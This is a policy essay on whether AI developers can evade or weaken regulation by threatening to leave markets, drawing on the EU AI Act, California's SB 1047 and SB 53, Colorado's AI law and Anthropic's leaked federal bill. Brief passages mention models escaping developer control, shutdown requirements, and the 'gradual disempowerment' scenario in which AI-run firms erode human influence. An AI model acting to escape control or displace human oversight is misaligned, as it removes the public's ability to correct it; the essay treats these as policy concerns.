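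A company that keeps its weights private can intervene after a release, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody could do that to K3. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chip controls might prevent a more dangerous model next year, but they can't protect a bank from a model that an attacker already has. The bank has to fix its own software, possibly with help from the same model.

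For harms like these, the best time to act is before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Congress could impose that duty on an American developer. It could also threaten Moonshot's American hosting contracts, but if Moonshot were willing to lose them, Congress would need Beijing's help to stop a release.

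## Can a company avoid a law by withdrawing from the market?

Most frontier AI companies keep their weights private and make their money by selling access, so a government can pressure them by deciding who may sell to its residents. The European Union relies on this. It has few leading developers of its own, but its AI Act binds companies that sell to its about 450 million residents. Moonshot, however, could give up its American customers and still publish its next model for anyone to download.

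### A law that follows the customer

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The article also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and companies elsewhere if their systems' output is used in the EU.

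OpenAI would therefore gain nothing under the Act by moving to Singapore. To escape the Act, it would have to stop serving Europeans, and even that might not be enough. Suppose a Spanish employer sends job applications to a company in India, which ranks them with an AI system. The system runs only in India, but the employer uses its output in Spain, so the Act applies. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, says that the rule covering output used in the EU is meant to prevent circumvention.

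The recital refers to output that the company intends for use in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that someone uses it there. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to contradict it. If an American client forwards an AI-written report to its Paris office, the AI company may therefore fall under the Act even though it blocks European customers. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) considers the Act's approach much broader than that of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

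The Act also excludes purely military systems and most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A developer that trained a dangerous model in California and used it only in its own American offices would escape most of the Act.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can ask providers of the most advanced models for information and for access to test a model, and it can require them to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's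 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail.

Fines based on worldwide turnover weigh more heavily on companies that make a small share of their sales in the EU. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, that is 15% of a year's European sales, which is painful but no reason to leave. If it makes only 3% of its sales there, the maximum fine equals a full year's European sales, and leaving might be the safer choice.

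### The Brussels effect

A company that has to follow European rules for its European customers may find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect. It works like the California effect in car emissions, but between countries. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it:

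1. The jurisdiction has a market that companies can't afford to lose.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and staff to write and enforce good rules.
3. It is willing to set stricter rules than other countries.
4. It regulates something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
5. Companies can't easily make one version for that market and another for everyone else.

The GDPR produced a strong effect of this kind. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans two rights that the law gives Europeans, to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. Writing before the AI Act was final, they expected parts of it to have a similar effect.

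One set of estimates put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% to 22%. A share that size is hard to give up, but how much a developer loses by leaving depends on whether it has spare computing power. A developer that has run out, as Moonshot had in July 2026, loses little because it can sell the same capacity to customers elsewhere.

The second condition is the weakest. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has too few staff, according to a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The study recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. GDPR enforcement also started slowly, with about 91 fines in the first year, but the total reached 990 by the end of 2021.

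The EU's rules are still stricter than most, although it has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. According to Lawfare, the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But Europe isn't always the strictest regulator. In June 2026, European customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government order.

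The fourth condition holds for consumers, who won't move abroad to get a better chatbot. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes it as producers' limited ability to divert business away from the market. Business customers have more choice about where they use AI. A bank could give an AI system to its New York staff instead of its Frankfurt staff, although the Act would still apply if the Frankfurt staff used the results.

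### One model or two?

The fifth condition decides whether a company takes European rules abroad, and software makes it doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits from selling one version worldwide with those from selling two. In simplified form, a company that has already decided to stay in Europe will sell its European version everywhere if

D > V + L

Here D is the cost of making and maintaining a second version for the rest of the world. V is the extra cost of applying European rules there, and L is the profit the company loses there because customers like the European version less.

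In an invented example, V is $50 million and L is $200 million, so selling a single version makes sense only if a second one would cost more than $250 million. The company will sell two versions if it can create the second by changing a setting in its app for $1 million, but only one if it would have to train another model for $500 million. L can also be negative, because some customers trust a product more if it meets European standards.

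D is high when the two versions have to separate early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. Late forking is usually cheap. In 2018, for example, Tesla used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

The table applies this to some of the Act's main duties. The last column is a judgement based on how developers build and sell models.

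| Duty | When the developer has to act | Can it easily confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect copyright holders' refusals | Before training | No, if the duty covers training abroad, which is disputed |
| Protect the weights from theft | During training and afterwards | No, because customers everywhere use the same weights |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Before and after release | It could, but would save little, because one set of tests covers the model everywhere |
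| Tell people they are talking to a machine | In the app | Yes |
| Block a feature or type of answer | After training, with filters or settings | Yes |

European rules on how developers train, test and guard their models may also protect people in Brazil, while rules on what users see will probably affect only users in Europe. It is hard to tell how much the European rules have protected people elsewhere so far, because several American developers had published safety policies before the EU AI Act's duties began, and California now requires such plans too.

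The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that the main causes of the effect, including Europe's importance as a buyer of digital services, are largely intact, and that overconfident lawmakers are the biggest threat to it. For frontier AI, how cheaply a company can create a separate version for Europe at a late stage seems at least as big a threat. A chemical company would need a second production line to make a different product for Europe, but an AI company may only need to check where a customer lives.

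### What companies have withheld

The clearest case of a company leaving a market and returning is OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority saw no legal basis for using such data in training and objected that ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it on 28 April.

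OpenAI returned to Italy under the same law after changing its service. It explained how it used personal data in training, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It could make all these changes without retraining its model. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company contested the fine. The quick return shows that OpenAI would make cheap changes to keep a medium-sized market, but we can't infer from it what the company would have done if Italy had insisted on a new model.

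A month after OpenAI returned to Italy, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it could "cease operating" in the whole EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act (Perrigo, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, 2023). Two days later he said it had "no plans to leave", according to DW. OpenAI withheld nothing from the EU. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that legislators wouldn't be "blackmailed by American companies" (The Decoder, *AI overregulation*, 2023). The final Act of 2024 included duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's first draft. In 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with those duties.

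Meta has held back more. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its main concern was how the GDPR applied to training on Europeans' data. The licences for Llama 3.2, released that September, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the multimodal models. Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Neither Meta nor the EU gave way over those two releases, but the ban was only a licence term, and anyone willing to break it could find a copy of the weights.

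Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish privacy regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts yet. It launched a text-only version in March 2025 and began training on the posts in May. By then, European regulators had clarified that companies could sometimes train on personal data without consent, and Meta had improved its notices and its objection form. The law stayed the same, and Meta waited until it knew what the law allowed, then adjusted its product.

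In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. But Meta stayed in the European market, where the Act applies to it with or without the code.

Most launch delays have been short. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, came out in December 2024 and reached the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, five months after American ones. Its live translation feature for AirPods reached the EU about three months late that year. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large technology companies to open some of their products to rivals. The law remained in force, and Apple said it had needed extra engineering time to comply. OpenAI left the EU, Switzerland and Britain out of its January 2026 launch of ChatGPT Health.

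Companies also delay launches because they need translations or lack computing power, so not every late product is a response to a law. When companies did blame a law, it was usually the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms might affect how large companies offer AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. There has been little time to find out whether a developer would leave the EU market rather than hand over a model for testing.

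### Staying in the market but outside the rules

A company can also keep its European customers and arrange its products so that the Act doesn't apply, or applies less. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and saves the company money. The paper sorts the tactics by aim: staying outside the Act's scope, qualifying for an exemption, or getting into a category with lighter duties.

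A company can try to stay outside the law's scope by having a person act on its AI system's output. It runs the system outside the EU and gives the output to an employee, also outside the EU, who makes a decision that affects someone in Europe. The company can then argue that only the employee's decision reached the EU. If the employee nearly always follows the system's advice, the person in Europe is exposed to the same errors as if the system had made the decision. The recital on circumvention weakens the company's argument, but Yew and colleagues think the employee's role could still leave room for dispute over who produced the output.

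This might work for a few thousand loan applications, but it would hardly work for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, because nobody could read them all. Providers of frontier models have more to gain from how the Act classifies models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 stayed below that threshold and nearly matched GPT-5, which was well above it. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had other reasons to save computing power, but another developer could stay under the threshold on purpose. The Commission can respond by classifying a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities.

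Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act and drew many of their examples from older laws. In one example, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Yew and colleagues admit that courts may reject some of the tactics they describe. They suggest that the EU close gaps through technical standards and clearer definitions, which it can do while the company is still selling there.

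### Who loses more when a company leaves?

If one AI company leaves Europe, its competitors take its customers. The Decoder thought OpenAI had never intended to leave more than 500 million customers to Google. When Google left the Chinese search market, Chinese companies took it over. Google's withdrawal didn't force the Chinese government to change its censorship rules, and it probably helped domestic companies that would obey them.

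The regulator loses more from a withdrawal when customers have no good substitute. If all the leading American developers left the EU together, European companies would have to rely on Mistral, open-weight models or older systems while their competitors abroad used better ones. These companies would soon complain to their governments. But the developers would need to leave together, or at least not undercut one another, and each would gain by staying after the others had gone. A small country is in a weaker position, because even a single developer might leave to avoid an expensive rule.

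A delay of a few months hurts both sides much less than withdrawal. The company postpones some sales, and Europeans wait for a feature that others are already testing. If the feature proves harmful, waiting may have helped them. Repeated delays could still hurt European businesses that compete on how quickly they adopt new tools.

Withdrawing a model from a market can protect people there from harm caused by its use in that market, but not from its misuse elsewhere. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, it protected most Italians from false statements the chatbot might have made to them, though some could get round the block. If a developer withdraws a model from Europe because it can't make the model safe, criminals elsewhere can still use it against Europeans. The EU would also have less power over the developer, because it couldn't threaten to block sales that had already stopped and would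 struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European customers or assets.

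## Does the threat to leave change laws when nobody leaves?

If legislators weaken a bill because they fear that companies will leave, there may be no visible evidence of that influence, not even a request from a company. It is easier to see when a company withdraws a product from Europe, because its customers notice. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much of the influence of business comes from legislators' fear that companies will leave.

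### Influence without asking

Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in "The Market as Prison" (1982). He pointed out that governments in a market economy can't order most companies to invest or hire, so they have to offer incentives. If a new rule lowers profits, companies cut investment and jobs without coordinating or intending to punish the government. Voters then blame the government for the unemployment. Politicians know this, so they avoid many reforms even when nobody has lobbied against them. Lindblom called the market a prison because the penalty for such reforms is automatic.

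*The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, a review of his book *Politics and Markets*, separates his claim that the privileged power of corporations is a problem for liberal market societies from his claim that the corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory. Only the first claim bears on whether governments can regulate AI, because a company can be undemocratic and still be unable to stop a law.

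Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined the first claim with a formal model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). They found that, with the right taxes and transfers, a government could divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any proportion without reducing investment. One such tax applies only to profit that owners don't reinvest.

An invented example shows why this can work. A shareholder can take out $100 of profit now, or reinvest it and take out $110 next year, a 10% return. Under a permanent 25% tax on whatever she takes out, she gives up $75 now to get $82.50 next year, still a 10% return. But if the government announces that the tax will start next year, she can have $100 now or $82.50 next year, so she takes the money out now. Przeworski and Wallerstein also concluded that policies that don't reduce investment once they are in force can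 reduce it while investors wait for them to start.

The example leaves out investment in other countries, which depends on the profits and moving costs in the relocation inequality. The model also covers a tax on withdrawn profit, not a safety rule, so it doesn't prove that governments can impose safety rules without triggering Lindblom's penalty. It does show that the penalty depends on how a government designs a policy and how much warning it gives.

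### Why a bluff can work

A threat to leave works only if legislators believe it, but they don't have to believe it very strongly. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion a year to a state, and a safety rule is worth $100 million a year to the state's residents. A legislator who wants the best result for the state should drop the rule if she sees more than a 10% chance that it will drive the company out. In general, she gives in if

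p × L > B

where p is the chance that the rule makes the company leave, L is what the state would lose, and B is the benefit of the rule.

A company can gain by exaggerating how likely it is to leave or how much the government would lose if it did. Signing a lease in another state is better evidence that a company might leave than saying so, because the lease costs money. If the Redwood Research argument is right that American developers can't leave the country, they are less likely to leave over a federal law, but they could still move to another state to avoid a state law.

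Legislators can lower p themselves by applying the law to every company that does business in the state, but they may not notice that this weakens the threat.

### California's two safety bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test such models for safety and have a way to shut them down. Brice (2024) reports in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the tech industry lobbied intensely against it. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi said the bill would "kill California tech", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Wiener answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business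 in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes early on that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry in mind. But he said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and because it ignored whether anyone used a model for risky purposes. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

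Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were inconsistent, so people may suspect a hidden one. Fear of losing the industry is plausible, but so are lobbying, campaign donations and his interest in running for president. We can't tell from the veto alone which of these mattered.

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, California's law on safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and no leading developer is known to have left California because of the law. The warnings about SB 1047 could still have been right, because SB 53 requires much less. It doesn't require developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 may be weaker because of the fear of an exodus, or because the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended starting with transparency.

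The 2025 law left out the shutdown duty, for whatever reason, but the question is still open. In September 2026 Newsom set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and one of its questions is whether developers must be able to shut down their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*).

### OpenAI promises to stay

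OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to put a new for-profit company at the centre of its business. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so he could go to court to stop it. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state got in the way (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). The company replied that it had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025).

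OpenAI spent months telling officials how much it mattered to California's economy. Then its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly promised Bonta in a call that he would neither leave the state nor sue it, even if Bonta blocked the plan. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California* also attributes this account to the Journal. If the account is right, Altman gave up his threat before he had the approval he wanted.

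Bonta agreed not to object on 27 October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

In the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either one. The notice gives him time to react, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly let him veto a move.

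San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had asked for OpenAI's assets to go to an independent charity instead. The coalition pointed to Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that moved assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s and later gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. Under Attorney General Bonta's deal, OpenAI's foundation holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, but many of the same people can sit on the boards of both. Coalition member Orson Aguilar saw the deal as a sign of how much influence a corporation can have.

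He may be right about the influence, but the threat to relocate probably doesn't explain it. California's law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, so OpenAI probably couldn't have escaped Bonta's review by moving its offices. Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the plan. Bonta might still have worried about jobs and tax revenue. The memorandum says that OpenAI brings California more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, though that figure suited both sides.

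### The founders who left

In the November 2026 election, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that leaders of technology companies threatened to move their homes and even their businesses if it passed. Some left before the vote. The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada late in 2025. His fortune was about $260 billion, so the tax could have cost him about $13 billion.

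These departures fit Przeworski and Wallerstein's point about anticipation. The union behind the tax chose an early residency date, but billionaires heard about the plan in time to move. A Stanford study described by CBS News estimated that those who left, including Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, took about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. It estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected.

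Brin used both exit and voice. He moved, then gave $102 million to the campaign against the tax, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. That was less than 1% of what the tax could have cost him. About 80 donors gave the campaign more than $333 million altogether, and opponents of the tax outspent supporters ten to one.

About 52% of voters rejected the tax, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Newsom and other opponents had argued that it would make rich people leave and that the state would lose their income tax. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that loss at less than $1 billion a year and the tax's one-time revenue at tens of billions, according to HeadTopics' *California billionaires tax fails*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, who supported the tax, noted that California had attracted more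 venture funding since the proposal appeared.

We can't tell from the result how many people voted no because they feared departures. Some opponents objected that nearly all the money would go to healthcare. But Californians were still willing to tax rich people who could leave. In the same election they extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on income over $1 million.

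Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. It bans retroactive taxes too. A future wealth tax would therefore need another ballot measure first, and unless that measure also lifted the ban on retroactive taxes, billionaires would have plenty of time to leave the state before the tax applied.

All this evidence is about where rich people live. Google's headquarters and engineers stayed in California, and the state's AI laws still apply to the company. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia probably gains more from AI than any other, supported the tax. He would have owed about $10 billion on his estimated fortune of $200 billion.

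### Colorado retreats

Colorado's 2024 AI law aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. The state postponed it until June 2026. By then, more than 300 business leaders were arguing that Colorado's regulations pushed companies to relocate, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies that had taken jobs elsewhere since 2019.

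That count doesn't tell us much about the AI law. It starts five years before the law passed, and it includes companies that considered Colorado but never came. It also leaves out arrivals, and Governor Jared Polis said that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving. Surveys that ask executives whether they might relocate are also weak evidence, because the executives know that saying yes may help to defeat the law and commits them to nothing.

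Palantir, a data-analysis company, did move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026, after naming Colorado's AI law as a possible burden in its filings to investors. But the law covered companies doing business in Colorado, so the move would not have freed Palantir from duties towards people there. Palantir had also moved to Denver from California only six years earlier, so it may find moving easier than most companies do.

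Rather than leave, Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its new AI law in April 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to change its Grok model to reflect the state's views on diversity, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side that month.

In May lawmakers introduced SB 189, which would replace the 2024 law with a narrower one that starts later and temporarily lets companies correct violations before facing penalties. Brianna Titone, one of the original sponsors, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic". The threats may have had some effect, but lawmakers also faced other pressures. Polis had expressed reservations about the law on the day he signed it, long before Palantir moved. The federal government was challenging it in court. The law also applied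 to hospitals, landlords and local employers, who wanted simpler rules but could not move to Texas because their patients, buildings and customers were in Colorado.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

European companies gave similar warnings. In June 2023 executives from more than 150 companies, including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, wrote in an open letter that the draft AI Act could drive innovative companies abroad. In July 2025 more than 40 companies asked for a two-year pause. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP, Germany's largest software company, wanted the EU to go further and rewrite its rules on AI and data.

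The European Commission said in July 2025 that it would not pause the AI Act. Four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The delay became law in July 2026, days before most of these rules were due to take effect. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, a year later than planned.

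Business had asked for this, and the sequence looks like a surrender to it. But Siemens could not have escaped the Act by moving abroad, because the Act applies based on where a company sells. Siemens could still have chosen to invest elsewhere first, which is the kind of slow loss Lindblom had in mind.

The EU also had a practical problem, because the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Washington was pressing the EU to relax its digital laws as well. If missing standards were the main reason for the postponement, the EU should enforce the duties soon after the standards arrive. Another postponement after that would suggest that the standards were an excuse. The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so legislators were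 not simply giving industry whatever it wanted.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for a weakened law leaves different traces, though more than one may be true of the same law.

| Why officials weakened the rule | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Structural power | Forecasts of lost jobs or investment, written before any company complained |
| A threat to leave | A change soon after a specific company threatened to go, made to a duty it could have escaped by going |
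| Lobbying | Changes that match lobbyists' requests, including requests from businesses that can't move |
| Competition between governments | Officials who cite a rival's lighter rules, or copy them |
| A rule that didn't work | A change limited to the faulty part, which officials restore once they fix it |

Structural power is the hardest to document. If officials never draft a rule because they expect investors to dislike it, there is no bill to compare with a final law, and perhaps no memo either. Researchers can compare similar governments that depend on an industry to different degrees, but no state without a Silicon Valley is otherwise similar enough to California.

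The threat to leave does not always stop laws from passing, even in states that badly want the industry. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes safety duties on large AI developers from January 2027. Lawmakers have since passed further AI bills, SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 in California.

Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. She negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. A developer that left New York would still have been subject to either version if it kept offering its models there. By the test in the table, her changes look more like a response to lobbying, or an attempt to match California, than a response to fear that developers would leave.

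### What election money bought

Lobbying in the 2026 elections is better documented than threats to leave. The AI industry had two rival networks of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic.

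According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the main dispute is whether Congress should override state AI laws.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Supported candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

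The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his June primary for a seat in Congress even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future. Scott Wiener won a seat with help from Public First.

The attack on Bores was meant to warn other legislators, but it also hurt the industry. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Leading the Future then became more cautious, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. In the NBC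 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres and the industry's donors.

Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. But the network may not need many loyal allies, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, which makes a federal AI law much easier to block than to pass.

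### Moving the rule instead of the company

Companies that dislike a state law can ask Congress to override, or pre-empt, it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department later intervened against Colorado.

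This campaign suggests that companies don't expect to escape state laws by moving. If OpenAI could avoid California's rules by opening an office in Nevada, its president would have less reason to spend millions on changing federal law. Pre-emption is also a political decision, because Congress takes a power away from the states and can choose whether to use it.

In September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary accord over legislation. Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord, which covers internal safety controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The companies may keep their promises, but they can abandon them without leaving the country or breaking the law. The accord could also make a binding law seem less urgent, which would benefit companies that oppose one.

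### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the same companies asked for binding rules in 2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the June order to Anthropic, executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that Trump's improvised controls were worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives wanted a formal framework. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

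A company can have several reasons to ask for regulation. It may think its products are dangerous, or it may want a rule that also binds its competitors. It may prefer a statute with known procedures to government demands that arrive without warning. These reasons are inconsistent with the view that capital is a single force that always resists constraint. But a company that helps write a rule can make it weaker than the one legislators would have passed without the company's involvement.

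Critics accused Anthropic of doing that. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

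The bill would give the government a new power, since no federal statute plainly lets it stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans. But if the bill's limits apply to export controls, it would also make an order like the one Anthropic received in June much harder to issue. Anthropic says the flaws behind that order were minor, and officials could hardly have shown a court that they threatened a billion dollars in damage.

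Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. They said the draft made it harder to block a model and set no standards for the independent evaluators who would check the companies' work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

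The day before the draft became public, Anthropic wrote to Newsom proposing that California let its attorney general ask a court to pause a dangerous model and require large developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI, in its own letter, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but not court orders.

Anthropic's two proposals don't fit together well. The federal draft, as leaked, could have overridden the risk reports and outside evaluations that the company was recommending to California. In the letter, developers pay for audits through a state-run fund, so no auditor depends on the company it audits. The federal draft instead lets a company pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

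## Could automation free capital from the workers and voters it depends on?

A company that threatens to leave has influence because governments want its jobs and taxes. Workers similarly have influence because companies need their labour, and governments need their taxes and sometimes their service as soldiers. If AI could do all this work, the owners of capital could stay in the same country, under the same laws, and still escape much of the pressure from workers and voters.

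People have used this dependence to win political rights. In April 1893 Belgian workers, most of whom couldn't vote, went on strike for about a week, and parliament gave the vote to all men over 25, with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries that conscripted mass armies in the world wars raised taxes on the rich far more than countries that didn't. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

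### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this influence without any AI system rebelling. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. All three also need human work and thought to function, which limits how far they can drift from what people want. If AI replaces that work, the limit disappears, and votes and purchases have less influence too.

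Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. Wages then become a smaller share of income, so ordinary people control a smaller share of spending. A bakery makes bread that people like because people buy it. If companies run by AI mostly bought chips, electricity and machines from one another, much of the economy would produce for those companies instead of for people. People might still grow richer for a while, even as their control over the economy shrank.

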